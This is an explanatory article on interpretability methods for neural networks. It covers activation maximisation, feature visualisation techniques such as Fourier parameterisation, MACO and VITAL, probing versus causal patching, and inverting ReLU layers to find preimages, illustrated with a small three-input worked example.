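# Activation inversion and feature visualisation: finding what a neural network's internal representations encode

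## Neurons, activations and two ways of working backwards from them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections on examples. Given an image or a sentence, the network computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, on the way to its output. Anyone with a copy of the network can read its activations exactly, but a person can learn almost nothing about a picture by looking at the four thousand decimals it produced. Feature visualisation and activation inversion are ways to get from these numbers back to something people can look at. Feature visualisation builds an input that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. Activation inversion starts from activations the network has already produced and searches for inputs that would produce them.

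The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) begins with the 1950s experiments of Hubel and Wiesel, who showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular angle. An artificial network is far easier to study, because the experimenter can record every neuron at once, calculate how a small change to the input would alter any of them, and overwrite any value to see the effect.

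### Units, layers and directions

A unit, or neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer is a group of units that take the same inputs, and their outputs are the inputs to the next layer. The list of a layer's outputs is called an activation vector.

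Take a network with three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and a layer of two units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3 − x1)

Unit h1 is zero unless x1 + x2 exceeds 1. Unit h2 is the amount by which x3 exceeds x1, or zero if it doesn't. For the input (0.6, 0.8, 0.9), the sums are 0.6 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.4 and 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged and the activation vector is (0.4, 0.3). Calculating activations from an input in this way is called a forward pass.

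An activation vector is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so two units give a plane and four thousand units give a space of four thousand dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space, and an activation excites it to the extent that the two point the same way. The dot product measures this by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With two units, the direction (1, 0) picks out h1 alone. The direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes both units, and the activation (0.4, 0.3) excites it by 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.48. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes how individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, a property called polysemanticity, and how this has pushed researchers towards directions that cut across many neurons.

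Working backwards also needs a way to measure how close two activations are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it ignores their lengths. The choice can change which activation counts as nearest. For example, the network can produce both (0.3, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.15). The first is closer to (0.4, 0.3) by Euclidean distance, at about 0.14 against 0.25. The second is closer by cosine distance, at exactly 0 against 0.04, because it points in the same direction as (0.4, 0.3) and is half as long. Cosine distance is undefined when ReLU sets both units to zero, as it does for the input (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), because a vector of zeros has no angle to any other vector.

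### Tokens, attention heads and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each layer adds its own output, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head takes a weighted mix of information from the streams of some tokens and adds the result to the stream of another. Between the attention steps are blocks of ordinary units, known as MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which process each token separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with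 every weight matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special standing, and anyone interpreting it has to think in terms of directions.

### Two backward questions, and a decoder

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) divides the early work on image networks into two groups, activation maximisation and code inversion. Activation maximisation looks for the input x that makes a unit's activation h1(x) as large as possible. Code inversion looks for an input x whose activation vector h(x) is as close as possible to a given vector a.

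The three-input network is simple enough that we can answer both questions by hand. Unit h1 reaches its maximum of 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, whatever the value of x3, because x3 has zero weight in h1. A visualisation of the best input for h1 would still have to show some value for x3, and a viewer could easily think that value mattered. Unit h2 reaches its maximum when x1 is 0 and x3 is 1, whatever the value of x2.

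For the inversion question, we start from an activation, here (0.4, 0.3). The input (0.6, 0.8, 0.9) produced it, but (0.5, 0.9, 0.8) and many other inputs give the same two numbers, because two numbers are not enough to determine three. The set of all these inputs is the activation's preimage. The layer has kept the information they share, which here is that x1 + x2 = 1.4 and x3 − x1 = 0.3, and discarded the information that varies among them.

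Activation maximisation characterises a unit over all possible inputs, including ones nobody would feed to the network, whereas inversion starts from one activation, usually produced by a real input, and shows how much of that input the layer preserves. Both methods usually begin with a random input and change it step by step to improve a score. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2022), in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, treat both as a single problem, inverting the network's function.

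Another method avoids the search by feeding the activation to a decoder, which is either a second network or a later part of the same one, and examining the output. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a decoder built for CaffeNet, an image classifier. An inner layer of CaffeNet turns an image into 4,096 numbers, and researchers trained a generator network to turn those numbers back into something like the original image. Once trained, such a decoder produces its output in one forward pass.

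The drawback is that the answer depends on the decoder as well as on the activation. Suppose someone trained a decoder for the three-input network on uniformly random inputs, with squared error as the penalty. Given (0.4, 0.3), the ideal decoder would return (0.55, 0.85, 0.85), the average of all the inputs that share that activation. This is a reasonable answer, but it gives no sign that other inputs produce the same activation. The CaffeNet generator has a worse problem, because its training also rewarded realism. A convincing detail in one of its images may come from the activation or from what the generator learned about photographs in general.

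### From spelling backwards to image classifiers

Network inversion is about as old as backpropagation, the method used to train modern networks. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, noticed that given any two of a network's input, weights and output, one can solve for the third. Solving for the output is ordinary use of the network, and solving for the weights is learning. To solve for the input, he kept the weights fixed and used backpropagation to adjust the input instead.

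His test case was a much smaller version of NETtalk, a network that converted spelling into sound. Williams trained it on seven words (can, car, con, wan, war, was and won) and then ran it backwards, presenting sounds one at a time and letting the letters adjust, typically for 50 steps per sound. The correct letter for a vowel sound sometimes depends on the consonant that follows. In every sequential run, the network clearly favoured the correct vowel once that consonant had been presented. Williams also recognised that inversion is generally underdetermined, which he saw as the main difficulty, so one must either impose several requirements at once or accept the solution nearest to some starting point. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, developed the same kind of iterative search for continuous multilayer networks and reported that its answer is not unique and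 depends on where the search begins.

Activation maximisation came later. To see what units beyond the first layer had learned, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched for the input of fixed overall size that activated each unit most. Their networks had three hidden layers (layers between input and output) and were trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting images, and most led to roughly the same pattern. They had expected messier results, because a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels. On 20 × 20 pixel patches, however, the search no longer converged on a single pattern, and they suspected that their earlier success had depended on simple data.

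*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the method to large image classifiers, and by 2015 other groups were reconstructing photographs from the activations of whole layers.

### What small networks are good for

A visualisation of a unit in a large image classifier may look like a dog's ear, but we have no independent record of what the unit "really" detects. Such a record can exist for a small network.

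It is sometimes possible to try every input. If we round each of the three-input network's values to one decimal place, there are only 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible inputs. A short program can run them all and find that exactly four yield (0.4, 0.3). We can then see that an inversion method has failed if it returns any other input or finds only two of the four.

Researchers can also choose a task whose correct solution they already know. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a four-layer transformer, 64 numbers wide, that earlier researchers had trained to predict the next symbol from an artificial random process. The process has three hidden states, and an ideal predictor has to track the probability of each state given the symbols so far. A formula gives both these probabilities and the correct prediction exactly. The researchers ran all 9,840 possible sequences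 of one to eight symbols. Because they knew what the network should represent and output, they could test an interpretation of its activations by changing them and checking whether the output changed as the formula requires.

Even very small networks can be hard to understand. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and biases), trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Another, with 16 units and 432 parameters, finds the right position in a list of ten numbers 95.3% of the time, but is still not fully understood despite serious effort. Some of its ReLU units have clear roles. One holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and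 another holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Most of the remaining units have denser connections, and ARC could not match them to parts of an algorithm.

ARC sets a high bar. It wants to deduce the network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as one could estimate it by running the network on random examples. In August 2026, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still described such models as remarkably challenging to interpret in full. Working on a toy model is a modest test of an interpretation method, so if a method fails it, there is little reason to trust that method on a model with billions of parameters.

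### Information that is present and information the network uses

Suppose the three-input network has a final output, y = 3 × h1. In the activation (0.4, 0.3), the value of h2 still shows that x3 exceeds x1 by 0.3. But the network does not use h2 to compute y, so replacing the 0.3 with zero leaves y at 1.2.

Neither way of working backwards shows whether the network uses the information it encodes. If an inversion method recovers a car's colour from a layer, that layer encoded the colour, but later layers may not use it. Similarly, activation maximisation can show what raises h2 without showing that h2 has no effect on the output.

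Testing whether a network uses the information in its activations requires changing them. The standard method is activation patching, which involves running the network on two inputs, copying part of the activation from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a vision transformer that counts up to ten black shapes on a grid and treats each patch of the image as a token. They also trained linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of activations. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total count from the token of a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens didn't change the output. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse on the same kind of token, but copying one object's activation from an image with two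 objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. A probe's success or failure at decoding something is therefore poor evidence of whether the network uses it.

*Pretty Linear Liars* reports a starker case and explains it. An ordinary least-squares probe read the hidden-state probabilities from the small transformer almost perfectly, with an error about 40 times smaller than that of a probe fitted with a penalty on large weights. But when Emneby and colleagues steered the network along each probe's directions, the least-squares probe's steering error was about 110 times larger than the other probe's, and its interventions barely changed the output.

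This result comes from how least squares sets a probe's weights. Along each of the activations' main axes of variation, the weight is the activations' covariance with the target (how closely the two vary together) divided by their variance. Where the activations hardly vary, the divisor is tiny, so even a faint correlation produces a very large weight, whether or not the network uses that axis. Penalising large weights adds a constant to the divisor, which prevents this. The researchers had run every sequence, so a shortage of data can't explain the result.

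They found the same pattern in Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, when they probed it for people's birth years. Transplanting the least-squares direction from one person's activation to another's did no better than leaving the activation alone, while the best penalised probe roughly halved the error. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) likewise reports that many of the features a probe relies on in a language model are readouts that do not drive the model's behaviour.

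Another method deletes information instead of swapping it. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed a property from the representation, measured how much the model's behaviour deteriorated, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the model's task depended on it.

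## Activation maximisation: building the input that excites a unit

Activation maximisation keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the input x with the highest score

a(x) − λR(x)

Here a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, R(x) is a penalty that is large for unrealistic inputs, and λ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. Backpropagation calculates the gradient of this score, which lists how fast the score would rise with each input value. The program then moves every value a small distance along the gradient and repeats:

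x ← x + ε × gradient

where ε is the step size. A deep network's score has many separate peaks, and the search climbs whichever one lies uphill from its starting point.

### Two steps on the three-input network

Gradient ascent on the unit h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) cannot change the input if it starts from (0.2, 0.3, 0.9). The sum inside the ReLU is −0.5 there, so h1 is zero. It stays zero after any small change to the input, so the gradient is zero too. One solution is to maximise the value before the ReLU, z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, whose gradient is (1, 1, 0) everywhere.

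With a step size of 0.5, the first step gives (0.7, 0.8, 0.9), where z1 is 0.5. The second gives (1.2, 1.3, 0.9). Inputs can't exceed 1, so the program clips this to (1, 1, 0.9), and h1 reaches its maximum of 1. x3 doesn't affect h1, so it stays at its starting value of 0.9.

A penalty of λ‖x‖², λ times the sum of the squared inputs, removes the leftover value in x3. If λ is 0.5, x3 halves at every step and the search approaches (1, 1, 0). But the penalty also acts on x1 and x2, and for any λ above 0.5 the best value for both is 1/(2λ). At λ = 0.75 they settle at about 0.67 and h1 falls to 0.33. At λ = 1 they settle at 0.5, their sum is exactly 1, and h1 is 0, so the penalty has removed the activation the search was meant to maximise. Even with a good choice of λ, the penalty, not the unit, drives x3 to 0.

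### Units, channels, classes and whole layers

In an image network, a unit usually belongs to a channel, a group of units that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) maximised whole channels for most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, their article about the image classifier GoogLeNet.

For an output class, one can maximise either the logit, which is the classifier's raw score, or the probability. The probability is e to the power of the logit, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all classes, so an image can raise it just by lowering the other logits. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images from logits. But Nguyen and colleagues note in their 2019 survey that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to excite the "impala" unit too, sometimes more strongly. They favour the probability when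 the aim is to show what is unique to one class.

DeepDream maximises the sum of the squared activations in a whole layer, typically starting from a photograph. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) introduced images of this kind to a wide public in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post. The gradient of h² is 2h times the gradient of h, so stronger units have more influence on each step, and a unit at zero has none. In the three-input network, the input (0.6, 0.8, 0.9) gives activations of 0.4 and 0.3, so the gradient is 0.8 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 0, 1) = (0.2, 0.8, 0.6). DeepDream therefore exaggerates whatever the layer already detects in the photograph, however faintly.

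### Why the search produces noise

Without a penalty, the search on a photograph-sized input almost always produces an image that strongly excites the unit but is unrecognisable to people. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image that strongly excites the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet but looks like coloured static.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colours contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1 changes a unit's total by 0.01. Moving every number by just 0.01 in the helpful direction then adds 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, to the total. A change of that size is too small to notice in a single pixel, and neighbouring pixels need not change in the same direction, so the combined change looks like static. Following the gradient can therefore raise the total without the large, coordinated changes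 needed to draw a pepper. The same sensitivity produces adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies them.

The network's architecture adds its own pattern. Many image networks shrink the picture by moving their filters several pixels at a time or by pooling small blocks into one value. Olah and colleagues found that each such operation adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient on its way back to the pixels, though they said they did not fully understand the noise. With enough optimisation steps, some of what the unit detects tends to appear, but the noise dominates it.

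Researchers often describe the problem in terms of frequency. An image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes across the picture, while high-frequency waves alternate from pixel to pixel. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) notes that natural images contain mostly low frequencies, whereas the gradient often has large high-frequency components. Most remedies try to correct this mismatch.

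### Smoothing and shifting

Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, while the row 0, 1, 0, 1, which contains the same values, has a total variation of 3. Using total variation as the penalty R(x) assumes that neighbouring pixels in natural images are alike. Blurring the image slightly at every step makes the same assumption and has a similar effect. The assumption fails at edges, so both methods also suppress outlines, stripes and fur that the unit may detect. A bilateral filter reduces this problem by smoothing the image while preserving its edges.

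Another remedy is to move the image at random before each step. A pattern that excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the pixel grid then grows stronger on one step and weaker on the next, while an eye or a wheel still excites the unit after a shift of a few pixels. The method assumes that small movements don't change what a natural image shows. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, rescaled them by up to 5%, rotated them by up to 5 degrees and shifted them again by up to 8 pixels.

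Smoothing and shifting only make small patches of the image look natural. As the survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes, an image for "bell pepper" may still contain several scattered pieces of pepper but no whole one. The picture alone does not show why. The network may have learned only the shiny green skin, which is enough to recognise a pepper. Or it may have learned the whole shape, but adding more skin was an easier way for the search to increase the unit's activation.

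### Searching over waves instead of pixels

In a Fourier parameterisation, the search adjusts the strengths of the waves that make up the image, with the low-frequency waves scaled up so that they change faster. For example, two neighbouring pixels can be written as p1 = m + 0.1d and p2 = m − 0.1d, where m is their average and d controls the difference between them. If the objective depends only on p1, ascent on the pixels changes only p1. Ascent on m and d moves m ten times as far as d, so a step of size 1 raises p1 by 1.01 and p2 by 0.99. The two pixels change by almost the same amount, which helps keep their values similar, as neighbouring values tend to be in a photograph.

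This parameterisation can still express every image, including pure noise. It changes the path of the search but not the objective's value for any image, so it assumes less than a penalty does. Olah and colleagues, who also separated the colour channels in this way, got considerably better images with the method, but were unsure whether it only speeds up the search or leads it to different maxima.

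The recipe is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi applied it to three convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer, running 1,000 steps per image. For the classes "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple", they recognised the expected features in all four networks' images, although those from the transformer were more diffuse. In the smallest network, early channels produced edges, middle ones produced honeycombs and grids, and late ones produced textures like fur and eyes. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) combines the Fourier method with wider rotations of up to 15 degrees for a network that analyses microscope images of neurons.

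### Generator networks as priors

A generator network replaces these simple assumptions with a learned one. With the CaffeNet generator, the search varies the generator's 4,096-number code c to maximise a(G(c)) − R(c), where G(c) is the resulting image. One change to the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way, so colours and overall shapes look much more natural. The assumption is that the generator can produce everything worth showing.

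As with any trained decoder, some details may come from the generator rather than the unit. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the generated images also had limited variety and resembled the nine real images that excited the unit most. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a more powerful generator, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, and optimises the text prompt, so it can find only images that Stable Diffusion can generate from a prompt.

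### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted to produce realistic images without a generator. They first measured what went wrong with the Fourier method on newer networks. A vision transformer's visualisations, averaged over all 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photograph collection, had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs. They had not seen this excess in older networks such as VGG.

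Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)), with r fixed and φ free

The operation F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image. Because the magnitudes are fixed, the search can't add energy to the high frequencies, even if that would raise the activation. The constraint relies on the assumption that natural images have roughly the same magnitudes and differ mainly in their phases. Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended much more on phase than on magnitude. At each step, MACO needs only random crops and a little added noise, instead of the Fourier method's dozen or so transformations.

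To compare the methods, they gave the images to six other classifiers. For images from ResNetV2, a convolutional network, these classifiers chose the intended class for 82% to 97% of MACO's images, against 20% to 64% for the Fourier method. For images from a vision transformer, the ranges were 48% to 84% for MACO and 25% to 62% for the Fourier method. A standard measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better) improved much less. On ResNetV2, MACO scored 313 and the Fourier method 318. MACO's images therefore contain more of what classifiers in general recognise, but by this measure they are still far from real photographs.

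MACO trades off activation against realism, as the penalty does in the three-input network. On the transformer FlexiViT, removing the random crops and the noise raised the average class logit from 5.1 to 11.7 but also increased the distance from real photographs from 208 to 325. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a network may rely on a spurious feature with an unnatural spectrum, which a method that fixes the spectrum may fail to show.

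### Units with several kinds of preferred input

These methods usually produce one image, but a unit may respond to very different inputs. For example, a second-layer unit that adds ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) computes the absolute difference between x1 and x2. It reaches its maximum at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A search that starts with x1 slightly larger than x2 will find only (1, 0), no matter how many steps it runs. The average of the two peaks, (0.5, 0.5), gives an activation of zero.

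Image classifiers have many such units. The "grocery store" output of CaffeNet responds to rows of fruit, to a cashier at a till and to a shopfront across a car park. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues suggested that an ordinary search mixes these, because different areas of the image develop towards different scenes. Random starting images don't help much, since they often lead to similar results. Their multifaceted feature visualisation chooses the starting images deliberately:

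1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record the 4,096 activations that each produces in a late layer.
2. Reduce these to 50 dimensions and then to two, using methods that keep similar images close together.
3. Divide the images into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest its centre and start activation maximisation from that blurry average.

The ten results for "bell pepper" include a single red pepper on white, several yellow ones, and green ones on a plant and on a chopping board. For a unit in a middle layer, which has no class of its own, the researchers clustered the 1,000 images that excited it most out of 50,000. The network classified some of the "grocery store" images more confidently as "custard apple" or "fig" than as "grocery store". Many of the training photographs for "grocery store" show rows of fruit, so these images accurately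 show what the unit responds to.

Researchers must choose the number of clusters, and the method can find only what the image collection contains. Olah and colleagues instead generated several images at once and added a term to the score that rewards differences between them. For one GoogLeNet unit, the ordinary image showed two eyes and looked like the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly detects fur. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon similar in colour and texture to the fur. However, rewarding differences can add irrelevant details to the images.

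Another GoogLeNet unit produced cats, foxes and cars. Varied pictures can show that a unit is polysemantic in this way, but they don't make it represent a single concept. It may help more to visualise a direction from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) used MACO to visualise the six units that contributed most to a classifier's decision, then checked whether the classifier gave the resulting image the same class. For a vision transformer, the class matched 11% of the time with ordinary units and 99% of the time with SAE features. For the convolutional network ResNet-50, it matched 92% of the time with ordinary units and 83% with SAE features. Some of the trouble with transformers may therefore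 come from the choice of units rather than the search.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) found a similar difference inside Stable Diffusion itself. This model generates a picture by gradually removing noise from a compressed version of it, and the researchers ran the search on that compressed version. Maximising one ordinary channel produced a jumble of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, with an activation of 14.3 compared with a normal range of 3 to 5. Maximising one SAE feature consistently produced strokes running from top left to bottom right. The real images that excited this feature had varied subjects and shared only that diagonal composition, which would have been easy to miss.

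The researchers began from an image that the model generated while they artificially boosted the feature. Every search they tried without this start collapsed into noise. The starting image could in principle have already shown what the feature encodes, but for the diagonal feature it was a fairly uniform grey-beige and less informative than the final result. The researchers judged all the images by eye.

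### Matching real activations

Instead of maximising the activation, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, collect real images that excite the unit, record their activations in several layers, and search for an image whose activations have the same distribution. Suppose a channel has the values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 at three positions in the generated image, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 in a real one. The method pairs the values by rank, so the targets for the generated image are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The search reduces the mean squared difference between the generated values and their targets, which is 0.06 here.

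Sorting discards the positions of the activations, so the new image doesn't have to copy the layout of any real one, but it does need about as many high values in each channel as real images have. Repeating a dog's ear twenty times would raise the activation of a "dog" unit, but it would also give the ear channels too many high values. The assumption is that an image is realistic if its activations occur in realistic proportions. For units in middle layers, the method also weights each activation by its contribution to the chosen unit. Otherwise, the image for a beak unit might also contain grass, because grass appears in many photographs of birds.

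To measure the gain, Görgün and colleagues gave the class visualisations to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, and counted how often it picked the right class out of ImageNet's 1,000:

| Images | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 65.7% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 63.5% | 68.2% | 56.0% |
| MACO | 12.9% | 7.2% | 3.9% | 17.5% |
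| Fourier method | 6.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 10.3% |

These are large gains, but the comparison is uneven. VITAL starts with photographs of the class it is visualising, while MACO uses only an average spectrum for all of ImageNet. VITAL's pineapple image is optimised to match the activations of pineapple photographs, so its resemblance to a pineapple is less surprising. VITAL also can't show how a unit responds to anything absent from the reference images, and showing such responses was one of the original reasons for generating inputs. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO, and two to three minutes to generate an image for a unit in a middle layer.

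### Changing natural images as little as possible

Zhou, Luo and colleagues argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (May 2026) that searching for one best image is a mistake. Maximising a(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable point of a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The penalty therefore acts as a crude model of natural images.

The most probable point of a high-dimensional distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample. If each of an image's 150,528 numbers is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey, the most probable image is uniformly grey, but practically every sample looks like static. Similarly, the input that excites a unit most may look nothing like the images that normally excite it.

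They therefore look for a whole distribution of images. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they want the one closest to p, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

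where β rises with the chosen level and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. If β is about 2.3, each extra unit of activation multiplies an image's probability by ten before rescaling. The shares become about 32%, 32% and 36%. Strongly activating images are now much more common, but among images with the same activation, the relative frequencies haven't changed. Selecting only images above a threshold gives a less stable picture, because a small change in the threshold can remove many of the examples.

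Nobody has an exact formula for p, so the researchers approximate it with a diffusion model. At each denoising step, they predict the finished image, calculate which direction would raise the feature's activation on it, and move the image slightly that way. The method uses no text prompt, so it can show features that are hard to put into words.

They tested it on 100 randomly chosen features of the image model DINOv3, with similar activation levels for each method. Four people and two language models rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared idea, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The new method averaged 2.92 among the human raters, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which optimises prompts. It also scored higher than MACO on two automatic measures of image quality, by 0.58 to 0.42 and by 6.8 to 4.5, but was practically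 level with DiffExplainer on the second. The comparison did not include VITAL.

This approach has the same problem as the generator. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior of natural images may favour plausible scenes and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. In one experiment, they also pulled the images towards a fixed text description while keeping the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. As they strengthened this pull, the content of the images changed substantially. The activation therefore left much of the content to be determined by other influences, such as the prior.

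### The strongest image and the most recognisable one

Neuroscientists face the same choice when they apply activation maximisation to models that predict the activity in a brain scan from a neural network's activations. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports interpretable images made without a generator, both for whole brain regions and for single voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan.

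Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, did the same with a newer model, which predicts responses at about 20,000 points on the cortex. They used a Fourier parameterisation and maximised the average response in one region minus the average elsewhere. For the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, all five runs produced facial features such as eyes, noses and jaws. The run with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like, and the clearest face they ever obtained had a lower predicted response than the highest-scoring image.

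The strongest greyscale image the search produced had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a face, although the comparison used only one photograph. Allowing colour raised the response slightly, to 0.343, but covered the face with pink and teal high-frequency texture. In an earlier set-up, optimising at low resolution first raised the ratio of the target region's response to the average of the other regions from 3.6 to 13.3. With fewer free values, the search had fewer ways to raise the response through texture alone.

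Bladon and Bent recommend running the search several times and choosing a representative image by eye instead of taking the one with the highest activation. That works well for a region already known to respond to faces. When a unit's role is unknown, the most recognisable image may just be the one that best matches the viewer's expectations, so researchers need to test separately whether the chosen image explains the unit.

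## Reconstructing an input from a whole layer

To invert the activation z = f(x) that a layer f produced from some input x, one can search for an input x′ that minimises

‖f(x′) − z‖² + λR(x′)

The first term is the squared Euclidean distance between the two activations, and R(x′) again penalises unrealistic inputs. Even a perfect match shows only that x′ and x belong to the same preimage, so the size and shape of the preimage matter.

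### The preimage of a small ReLU layer

Suppose the three-input network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and h2 = ReLU(x3 − x1), produces the activation (0.5, 0). Unit h1 is active, so x1 + x2 must equal 1.5. Unit h2 is inactive, so we know only that x3 ≤ x1. Since inputs lie between 0 and 1, the preimage is a flat, four-sided region with corners at (0.5, 1, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5), (1, 0.5, 0) and (1, 0.5, 1).

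For the activation (0.5, 0.2), h2 is also active and gives a second equation, x3 = x1 + 0.2. The preimage shrinks to the line segment from (0.5, 1, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.7, 1). When both units are inactive, there are no equations, and the preimage is a solid region that fills a sixth of the cube of possible inputs. A preimage can also be empty, as *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) points out. For example, to produce (0.8, 0.5), x1 would have to be at least 0.8 and x3 at least 1.3, which is outside the cube.

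A method that returns one input shows little of this. For (0.5, 0), with the penalty ‖x′‖² and a tiny λ, the search approaches (0.75, 0.75, 0), the smallest input in the preimage. As in activation maximisation, the penalty alone sets x3 to zero, and a larger λ reduces accuracy. At λ = 0.1 the search returns about (0.71, 0.71, 0), which gives h1 = 0.43 instead of 0.5. A decoder trained with squared error on uniformly random inputs would return the average of the region, about (0.78, 0.72, 0.39).

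The same method works for any ReLU layer, as *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) explains. Each active unit gives an equation that the input must satisfy, and each inactive unit gives an inequality. With n inputs and k active units whose weights are independent, the preimage normally has n − k dimensions. For a single layer, the preimage is also convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The preimage of a deeper network may not be convex. For the absolute-difference unit described earlier, (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to the same preimage but their average does not, so a decoder that averages can return an input outside the preimage.

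### Searching for one matching image

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, ran this search on a close copy of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They started from random noise and used two penalties. One adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps them within a normal range. The other is a variant of total variation that squares the differences between neighbouring pixels. Ordinary total variation is 1 for both the abrupt row 0, 0, 1, 1 and the gradual row 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, and it left isolated spikes in the reconstructions. With squared differences, the penalty for the gradual row is only ⅓, so the search spreads changes out. This removed the spikes but made edges look washed out.

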